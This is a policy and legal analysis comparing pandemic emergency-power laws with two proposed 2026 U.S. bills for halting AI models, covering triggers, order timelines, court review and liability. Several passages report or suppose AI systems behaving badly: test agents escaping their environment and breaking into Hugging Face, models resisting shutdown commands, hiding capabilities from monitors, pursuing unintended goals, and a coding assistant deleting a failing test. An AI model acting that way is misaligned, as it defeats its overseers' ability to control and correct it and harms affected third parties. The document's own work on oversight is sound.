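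In *Governors Slightly More Bound*, Diller (2024) argues that the act still lets governors rule by emergency indefinitely, and that any competent governor could satisfy its procedures fairly easily. He thinks adopting the act would be a step backward for states that have already reformed their laws, but an improvement for those whose governors still have broad, unchecked powers. He may underrate the published record, which would give court challengers evidence. But a judge who finds a renewal rational must uphold it, even if most voters and legislators want the emergency to end.

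ALEC's rival model, the *Emergency Power Limitation Act*, is much stricter. It requires emergency measures to be narrowly tailored to a compelling health or safety purpose. According to Gatter's summary, orders would expire after seven days if the legislature is in session, or otherwise after 30 days unless it ratifies them. A governor could not reissue an expired order during the same emergency.

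For the commission's act, Community Commons' *Public Health Emergency Authority Act* points to a map, a bill list and an enactment history.

### Accountability or delay

Supporters of the limits argue that a governor should not make the most important decisions in a state for months without a vote. The political scientist Joseph Postell wants legislatures to limit the length of declarations, meet for more of the year, and be able to cancel individual orders as well as whole emergencies. He also suggests expiry dates for emergency statutes themselves, so that governors cannot use decades-old laws, such as Michigan's 1945 law, for crises that nobody had in mind when the laws were written.

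The argument for involving legislatures is strongest for the later months of an emergency. In March 2020, governors had to act before anyone knew much about the virus. By that autumn, deciding whether to keep restaurants closed meant weighing infections against jobs and schooling, which is the kind of choice legislatures exist to make.

Critics reply that legislatures are badly suited to managing an outbreak. Platt and colleagues point out that many were not in session when COVID-19 arrived. They also worry that vague limits will discourage officials from acting at all. One Idaho law requires emergency measures to be "essential to protect life or property", so a health officer might hesitate to issue an order that a judge could later find useful but not essential.

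There is some evidence that the orders themselves worked. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which case rates fell faster over three weeks in 2020 in 2,647 counties with stay-at-home orders than in 368 counties without them. The two groups of counties probably differed in other ways, such as population density. Even if the orders saved many lives in spring 2020, we still would not know whether a legislature voting 30 days later would have ended them too soon.

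There is no direct evidence about the effects of the new laws, and the Center for Public Health Law Research found no evaluations when it looked in 2022. Researchers could compare how quickly states with and without the limits respond to the next serious outbreak. However, the states with the strictest limits also tend to have leaders less willing to issue orders, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the law from that of politics.

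The wording of the laws suggests where delay is likely. A time limit starts only after a governor declares an emergency, so it would not have slowed any of the declarations in March 2020. With a limit of about 33 days, legislatures would have had to vote on an extension around mid-April, near the peak of the first wave in some states. An emergency could lapse because lawmakers cannot meet or agree, but a state could reduce that risk by letting them vote remotely. Bans on particular orders are more dangerous because they apply from the first day of an emergency, even to new diseases. For example, a Kansas health officer facing a new outbreak can no longer limit gatherings while waiting for someone else to act.

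Mello and Gostin (2023), in *Public Health Law Modernization 2.0*, recommend keeping the essential powers but adding meaningful legislative checks, stricter standards for executive orders, ways for the public to comment, and clearer authority for orders that affect whole groups of people. Gostin's 2001 act had left emergency renewals to the governor alone.

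## The AI shutdown bills of 2026 compared with the pandemic statutes

On June 12, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the U.S. government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. The models were offline for 18 days. Congress had never passed a law for shutting down an AI model, and the government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the government had most likely used its export-control powers. The next month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill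 unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

On July 23, House members introduced two bills that would create halt orders, which are government orders to suspend or restrict an AI model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917).

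### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Most of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) deals with safety reports and audits, but section 8 contains emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's training, release or internal use of a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users and purposes. The secretary could also let a model keep running with specified safeguards.

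A new under secretary for AI security could raise the 10²⁶ threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires this official to consider advances in efficiency, but those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a company build an equally dangerous model with less computation.

The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

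- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

A secretary could plausibly use section 8 against dangers that are serious but not urgent, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that definition, the harm itself need not be close. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon two years from now arguably poses a present risk, though a judge might read "imminent" more strictly.

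Orders come in two stages. The secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

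If the secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. Section 8 itself does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary who has published none can skip the assessment.

Every order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets the criteria or the risk has passed, and must answer within 14 days when a company asks for the order to be lifted.

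A company has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order. The secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, show the company the information behind the order, and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the secretary who issued the order also makes this decision and can choose the hearing officer.

No court can review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse and never issues a final one, it seems no court could ever decide whether the order was justified. Such an order could easily cover a shutdown as long as Anthropic's. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review final orders, but it can block one only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Filing a lawsuit does not pause the order.

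Four congressional committees must receive each order within three days and a report on the use of the power at least twice a year, but they do not get a vote.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could sue to stop any other action taken substantially for that reason. An administration could try to get around this clause by citing national security authorities, as the June directive reportedly did, and arguing that catastrophic risk was not its reason for acting.

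A company that disobeys an order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anyone who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless an order provides otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by slightly retraining the model.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

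The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the shutdown power to the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not cover a company that has built a powerful model but not yet sold access to one. The bill's list of actions also omits stopping training.

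Unlike section 8, the bill requires companies to prepare by maintaining the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The secretary must also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to a backup system. These options would matter to a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

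The secretary could order a shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. An incident qualifies if a model's unintended behavior causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It can also qualify without any harm if the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the clause on unintended goals could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over something so minor.

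Events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. This exception sensibly lets companies provoke bad behavior in a laboratory without risking a shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). But the agents in that break-in were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, the government could argue that the agents left the test when they reached another company's computers. OpenAI could argue the opposite, and the sponsors should settle the question in the bill's text.

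After receiving an order, a company must preserve the model and records of its activity, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and failing to maintain the shutdown capability up to $2 million a day.

The bill does not specify when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted.

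### One order under both bills

Suppose a model managing a customer's computer systems blocks a shutdown command and starts breaking into other companies' servers. The commerce secretary concludes that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage. If both bills were law, the two secretaries could each issue an order that day without advance notice.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
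|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect on delivery | The company must confirm as soon as practicable that it has obeyed |
| 1 | The company asks the secretary to lift the order | The company can already go to a federal appeals court |
| 2 | | Last day to ask the secretary to reconsider |
| 3 | Congress must have the order by now | The secretary must report to Congress, but with no deadline |
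| 5 | The company asks for a hearing | |
| 7 | | Last day for the secretary to answer; silence counts as refusal |
| 15 | The secretary must answer the day 1 request | The company's incident report is due |
| 35 | The secretary must decide the hearing | |
| 40 | The secretary issues a final order, and the company can sue | |
| 60 | | Last day to go to court |
| 130 | The final order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding | The order is still in force |
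| 220 | A first renewal lapses | The order is still in force |

If the secretary had not issued the final order by day 42, the provisional order would have lapsed a week after the hearing decision. If the secretary had missed the hearing deadline, no final order could have been issued, and the provisional order would have lapsed on day 45. Government delay therefore helps the company under the FRONTIER Act but hurts it under the AI Kill Switch Act.

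The company would reach a judge much sooner under the AI Kill Switch Act, but if it lost, the Act would set no date for the government to justify the order again.

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that authorizes such orders on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly refers to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it, so the homeland security secretary's order in this example might be unenforceable, though Congress could fix this with one sentence.

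### The clauses beside their pandemic counterparts

| Clause | AI bills | Pandemic counterpart | What the COVID-19 record suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | A cabinet secretary, after consulting officials who cannot block the order | The health secretary or the CDC director | Consultation is a weak check. A senior CDC official's refusal to sign delayed the border order by a few weeks at most |
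| Trigger | FRONTIER: a risk of mass harm. Kill Switch: an incident | Section 319: a public health emergency "exists" | A loose trigger let Azar act early, but his declaration authorized little by itself. A halt order does much more |
| Power | Both bills expressly let officials suspend a model's use | Section 361's "other measures" | Clear wording would avoid the dispute over whether the CDC could stop cruise ships |
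| Duration | FRONTIER: 45 days, then 90 at a time. Kill Switch: no limit | 90-day emergency determinations; border expulsions with no end date | Secretaries gave the same reason in twelve renewals, so requiring a new finding is an improvement. The open-ended border order outlasted its health purpose |
| Conditions for lifting | FRONTIER: stated in every order. Kill Switch: none | The Conditional Sailing Order | Criteria need instructions to go with them. Cruise lines waited months for the CDC's |
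| Courts | FRONTIER: after a final order. Kill Switch: immediately | The Model Act's quarantine hearings, usually within 15 days | Florida won its ruling 15 months after the first No Sail Order. Neither AI bill sets a deadline for a court's decision |
| Congress | Notice but no vote | Notice of section 319 determinations within 48 hours | Notice gave Congress no way to end the emergency |
| Other laws | FRONTIER: section 8 is the only route | Michigan's two emergency laws | Whitmer continued her emergency for five months under the second law, so limits must cover the alternatives |
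| Preparation | Kill Switch: shutdown capability in advance | Crew plans that the CDC required after cruises stopped | Companies and officials lost months writing plans during the emergency |
| Checking compliance | Kill Switch: audits and inspections | CDC checks on cruise ships | Cruise lines followed the ban better than the detailed rules, so partial restrictions need more checking |

### Where the comparison weakens

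A halt order would be most like the single-ship no-sail orders that the CDC issued before 2020. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an order would be easy to deliver and supervise. But a halt order could send one company's customers to its rivals, unlike the 2020 cruise order, which covered all large ships. An administration could use such an order to punish a company it dislikes. Just Security noted speculation that the government had targeted Anthropic, which the government had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic maintained the weaknesses that prompted the June directive were minor and common to other models. Because a halt order can single out one company, it needs outside review sooner than an order that applies to a whole industry.

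AI incidents can also move faster than outbreaks, since a virus takes days or weeks to spread widely but AI agents could attack many computer systems within hours. Even a provisional order takes time to write and deliver, so the company would usually have to act first, as the cruise lines did when they paused a day before the CDC's order. A halt order might therefore do more to stop a company from restarting a model too soon than to stop the first attack. It would also do little about a model that someone has already copied or published, since section 8 binds the developer and people working with the developer, not a stranger running a downloaded copy.

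In early 2020, evidence about COVID-19 came from hospitals, laboratories and governments around the world, whereas evidence about an AI model's behavior is mostly in its developer's own records. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers with access to those records. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Verifiers could lose their licenses for missing serious problems, which would give them a reason to report a client. But the referral requirement would apply only to verifiers for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

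The AI Kill Switch Act lets the homeland security secretary demand documents and testimony, but it gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and a company that expects a shutdown has a strong incentive to wait the full 15 days.

Secrecy is harder to avoid with AI than with a disease. The CDC published its cruise and border orders, so outside experts could criticize its reasoning. Publishing the full reasons for halting an AI model could teach attackers how to misuse it. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Congress would receive both, with a classified annex if needed. That is better than the unpublished directive of June, but users could still lose access to a model for up to 45 days without an official explanation. The secretary could at least announce a provisional order and its scope and expiry date without revealing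 anything useful to an attacker.

Officials also have much less experience with dangerous AI models than with epidemics. When Judge Merryday reviewed the cruise order, he could compare it with a long record of ship quarantines. No such record exists for dangerous models, so a commerce secretary would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never have happened before, and a judge would have little basis for calling the estimate unreasonable. COVID-19 was also new in January 2020, but doctors could compare it with other respiratory viruses, and within weeks they had case counts. If the government shuts down a model early, officials may never get comparable evidence about its danger.

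People gained immunity to COVID-19 through vaccination and infection, but a stored model is as dangerous after 200 days as it was on the first, unless its developer fixes it or adds safeguards. Repeated renewals of a halt order could therefore be justified even if nothing had changed. The criteria for lifting an order matter more than they did in the pandemic, because a secretary cannot wait for the emergency to pass.

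### Supporters, critics and progress by December 2026

In Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu argued that AI systems need kill switches and that the government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The June directive supports his point about process. Just Security warned that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be able to act only through one-off private directives, which leave the public unsure what the threat is.

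FRONTIER Act supporters emphasized other parts of the bill. In a statement released by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, said incidents like the July escape "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but wanted further changes, according to a press release copied by Capitol Releases. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, singled out the emergency authority as unique.

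In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The whistleblower objection matters especially for section 8. If the evidence is inside the company, an employee may be the first person outside management's control to know about a danger. The bill's sponsors could add protection for employees who report dangers without weakening any of the limits on the secretary.

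A rival bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it. Testing could prevent some emergencies, but it would not replace a power to stop a model during development, because the Hugging Face attack came from models that were still being tested.

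In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and FRONTIER Act cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models during development (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but cautioned that it might take time.

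Neither shutdown bill had become law by early December 2026. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service, so the emergency clauses may change. If Congress does not pass the bills before its term ends in early January 2027, they will expire and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are due to control both chambers in the new Congress (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Both bills have sponsors from each party, which should help them, but a Democratic Congress might be less willing to let a Trump cabinet secretary shut down a company's model without a judge's approval.

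## Who is liable when a company obeys an AI halt order

Suppose the commerce secretary halts a model under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The developer blocks all access, and the cloud provider that hosts the model shuts down the servers. Three lawsuits follow:

- A hospital used the model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. During the outage a pharmacist missed one, and the hospital had to compensate the patient. It wants the two companies to pay it back.
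- An insurer used the model to process claims. It lost $3 million and sues for breach of contract.
- A shareholder sues the developer because its share price collapsed.

Neither shutdown bill mentions such lawsuits, and no court has decided one because neither bill is law. Any prediction is therefore an inference from general American law, which varies by state.

### The hospital's injury claim

The hospital must show that the companies were careless and that this caused the injury. Carelessness is hard to show when a company turned off a model that federal law forbids it to run. A state court probably could not award damages for the developer's failure to keep the model running, because federal law overrides a state duty that a company can meet only by disobeying a federal order.

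The hospital has a better argument about how the companies shut the model down. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to include a timeline for compliance. If the order allowed six hours and the developer cut everyone off immediately, the hospital lost time it could have used to put a second pharmacist on duty. Section 8 does not require the developer to warn users, but the AI Kill Switch Act does, "to the extent practicable". A developer that ignored this duty after an order under that bill would have broken a safety rule, which many courts treat as evidence of carelessness. The companies would reply that any online service can fail and that the hospital should have had a backup, and a jury could divide the blame.

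The hospital could also sue over the defect that made the model dangerous. But a judge might consider the patient's injury too remote from that defect, because it resulted from the model being off rather than from an attack by the model.

### The insurer's contract claim

Judges generally excuse a company from doing what a government order forbids. The developer could raise three overlapping defenses:

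- **Illegality.** A court will not enforce a promise to do something unlawful.
- **Impossibility.** An unexpected event, which can be a government order, prevented the developer from keeping its promise.
- **Force majeure.** The contract itself lists events, such as wars or government orders, that excuse a failure to perform.

These defenses would probably defeat most of the insurer's claim, but a company usually cannot rely on an event it caused. The insurer could use the findings in a final order as evidence that the developer's carelessness led to the shutdown.

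The defenses also cover only what the order requires. In June 2026 the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, and the company disabled them for everyone. An American customer could argue that the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic could answer that it had no quick way to tell its users apart, which would be a good defense if true. Section 8 also allows partial orders, so the same dispute could easily arise under it.

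Since that shutdown, customers can also argue that a halt is foreseeable and that a developer who promises uninterrupted service accepts the risk. Developers can avoid this argument by rewriting their contracts. Even a developer with a complete defense would usually have to refund the fees that the insurer had prepaid for the weeks without service.

### The shareholder's claim

Obeying an order is not fraud, and judges rarely second-guess directors for complying with the law. The shareholder needs to show that the developer misled investors beforehand, for example by calling the model safe when executives knew that internal tests had gone badly. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of outside audits, which would give shareholders more statements to check.

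The bill gives little weight to investors' losses. A fall in share prices does not count toward the $1 billion in property damage that can make a risk catastrophic.

### Why the cloud provider is exposed

A section 8 order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone who, "with actual notice of the order, acts in concert or participation with" them in the activity the order stops. No clause mentions cloud companies, but a provider that knows about the order and keeps the servers running would probably fit this description. It could then face the same penalties as the developer.

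So a cautious provider will switch the model off. But the secretary only has to serve the order on the developer, so the provider may first hear of it from a news report or a worried employee. If the provider acts on a false rumor, or closes the developer's whole account when the order covers one model, the developer can sue it for breach of contract. Under section 8, only the developer has the right to request a hearing, see the evidence or apply to have the order lifted.

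The AI Kill Switch Act could cover a provider directly. A large cloud company that resells another firm's model could meet all of the bill's conditions for coverage, while one that only rents out servers might not.

### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. A developer who sought compensation on this ground would probably lose, because the secretary would be forbidding a use of the model, not acquiring it. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for more useful mines.

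In 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords seek compensation for the CDC's eviction ban. But that ban kept tenants in the landlords' buildings, whereas a halt order gives no one else possession of the model. The developer's claim for compensation would be stronger if the secretary kept renewing the order for years or had issued it against a harmless model.

Judges also consider what owners could reasonably expect to do with their property. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. They have constitutional due process challenges in mind, but a definition would help here too. A developer that knew from the start that it could run a model only on certain conditions would have weaker grounds to object when the government enforced them.

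Neither bill offers compensation. A developer can sue if officials bypass section 8, but it can only ask a court to declare the action unlawful or stop it, since the clause does not mention money. The hospital could not easily sue the government either, because the law that allows negligence suits against the United States excludes officials' policy judgments.

### Immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act contains one liability shield. Section 5(q) would make the licensed verifiers who assess the largest developers' safety measures immune from "all claims for loss caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" a catastrophic risk that materializes in a model they assessed. The *National Survey of COVID-19 Medical Malpractice Immunity Legislation* (2021) describes the PREP Act declaration for COVID-19 in almost the same words.

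The exception also comes from the PREP Act. An injured person can sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which section 5(q) defines by citing the PREP Act. The section also copies the PREP Act's high standard of proof and its delay before plaintiffs can demand documents. A verifier that followed the act and the government's rules and recommendations has a complete defense.

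Verifiers would get immunity more easily than vaccine makers do, because they would need only a license at the time of the assessment. No official would have to declare an emergency, choose what to cover or set an end date. But plaintiffs could sue verifiers in any appropriate federal district court, not only in Washington, D.C.

Section 5(q) creates no compensation fund. This matters less than it would under the PREP Act, because developers stay liable to injured people. But a developer might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and injured people could not then collect from the verifier's insurance.

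There is a case for the bill's protection of verifiers, because a firm that earns a modest fee for an assessment could otherwise face claims for billions of dollars, and few insurers would cover it. Policy Gradients praises the bill for relying on verifiers' assessments instead of fixing technical standards in law, but that flexibility leaves verifiers with more judgments to defend in court. The bill requires GAO to report each year on barriers to entering the verification market, and those reports could show whether fear of lawsuits is one of them.

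But the immunity fits the verifiers' work badly in at least three ways.

1. It may not protect a verifier that raises a false alarm. Suppose a verifier refers a model to the commerce secretary as the bill requires, the secretary halts it, and the danger turns out not to exist. No risk has materialized, so the shield arguably does not apply if the developer sues over the lost business. A verifier that misses a real danger is immune when the catastrophe happens. The verifier could defend its referral by pointing to its legal duty, and one that misses dangers can lose its license, but the bill should protect honest referrals at least as well as honest mistakes.

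2. It gives more protection after larger disasters. The immunity begins at the bill's threshold for a catastrophic risk, so a verifier might be open to an ordinary negligence suit over an accident that kills ten people but immune from one over an accident that kills a hundred.

3. It blocks every claim for property damage. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue a verifier that had deliberately lied about the model, since the exception covers only death and serious physical injury.

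The borrowed wording would also revive two disputes from the nursing home cases. Judges spent years deciding what "relating to" meant and which courts should hear the cases, and section 5(q) settles neither question for negligence suits.

### Shields for obeying orders in older laws

Congress has previously protected companies that obey emergency orders. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, bars damages and penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. The protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid. A federal rule on energy supplies repeats this protection for compliance with any "official action" (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

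Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought it reasonably likely that the government would use the Defense Production Act's power over contracts and resources to oversee AI. The act's main powers were due to expire in September 2025, so a new order would depend on a later extension. If the government halted a model under that act, section 707 would presumably protect the developer and the cloud provider from liability. The FRONTIER Act would prevent officials from using the Defense Production Act against an imminent catastrophic risk, and its section 8 does not include a similar protection.

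Congress gave power plants a narrower protection from liability after a dispute near Washington. In August 2005 the energy company Mirant closed its Potomac River plant after Virginia objected to the plant's air pollution. That December the Department of Energy ordered the plant to reopen to protect the capital's electricity supply, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. In February 2007 the plant exceeded an air quality limit while operating under a federal order, and Virginia later fined Mirant. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2012* (2012) argued that the law was forcing plant owners to disobey either the federal government or their state.

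Congress fixed the problem in 2015 by amending section 202(c). A company does not violate environmental law by doing what is necessary to comply with an emergency order, even if a court later overturns the order. This protection does not block other lawsuits. If the parties to an order cannot agree on terms, the government can decide what one should pay another.

The same 2015 law lets the energy secretary order emergency measures after the president finds a threat to the security of the electricity grid (Smith and Singh, 2015, *Transportation Infrastructure Law Includes Provisions on Energy Security*). Section 215A gives companies that obey similar protection from liability, but a court does not have to dismiss a suit over gross negligence in how a company carried out the order.

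| Law | What the shield covers | If a court rejects the order | Careless compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Damages and penalties | Protection continues | No stated exception |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Violations of environmental law | Protection continues | Covers only what was necessary to comply |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Violations of environmental law and of the Federal Power Act | Protection continues for environmental violations | Suits over gross negligence can proceed |
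| Model Act | Deaths, injuries and property damage | Not addressed | No protection for gross negligence |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Nothing | | |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing | | |

The Model Act would be a poor template for protecting developers. Its immunity does not clearly cover companies that act under orders. It also excludes companies that helped cause the emergency, which could easily include a developer whose dangerous model led to the order, though it might not include the developer's cloud provider.

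### What a shield for halt orders should cover

A developer facing penalties of $10 million a day will obey a halt order with or without immunity from lawsuits. The stronger reason for immunity is that customers could otherwise sue in many different courts over a shutdown that the government required. Immunity would also help cloud providers, which have less information and fewer rights under section 8 than developers do. The main objection is that companies with immunity have less reason to warn customers or prepare backups. A good immunity clause would therefore be narrow, and Congress would have to settle four questions.

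The liability shield should cover the act of switching off the model, even if a court later overturns the order, but not whatever made the model dangerous. Otherwise, a developer could gain protection from its victims' lawsuits because its model was dangerous enough for the government to shut down. ALEC's *Liability Protection for Employers in a Declared Disaster or Public Emergency Act*, a model bill for states, shows how a broad clause could do this. Where no emergency rules or guidance apply, it limits liability to recklessness or willful misconduct for any action "arising out of" a declared emergency.

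For careless shutdowns, Section 215A's exception for gross negligence is a reasonable starting point, because engineers with only hours to act will make mistakes. But ordinary negligence might be a better standard for steps a developer can prepare in advance, such as a system for warning hospitals. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the homeland security secretary to consider requiring backup systems, and Congress could make liability protection depend on having them.

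A developer might switch off its model when the secretary warns it that an order is coming. The government wants this, but the developer's defenses of illegality and impossibility are weaker because nobody has yet forbidden it to keep running the model. Section 202(c) covers "voluntary" compliance, but apparently only with an order that already exists.

A company can also face liability after an order ends. Mirant's Potrero plant in San Francisco ran beyond its usual limit in 2001 with regulators' approval, but the city and environmental groups sued over operations that continued after a federal emergency order expired. A developer that keeps its model off for an extra week of testing after a halt order ends could face a similar lawsuit.

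Congress could protect a company from liability for a shutdown for a few days after the secretary's written notice and for a short period after an order lapses. Without those limits, a company might use a supposed danger to escape an unprofitable contract.

If the shield blocks the hospital's claim over the outage, the hospital or its patient bears the losses from a halt meant to protect everyone else. Businesses can insure themselves against lost income, so public money should go first to people with serious physical injuries. Congress could raise the money from the largest developers, which would already pay fees under the FRONTIER Act to cover the cost of registering them. Congress should not copy CICP's one-year filing deadline, since a patient may not learn for months that a hospital's software was off when a doctor made a mistake.
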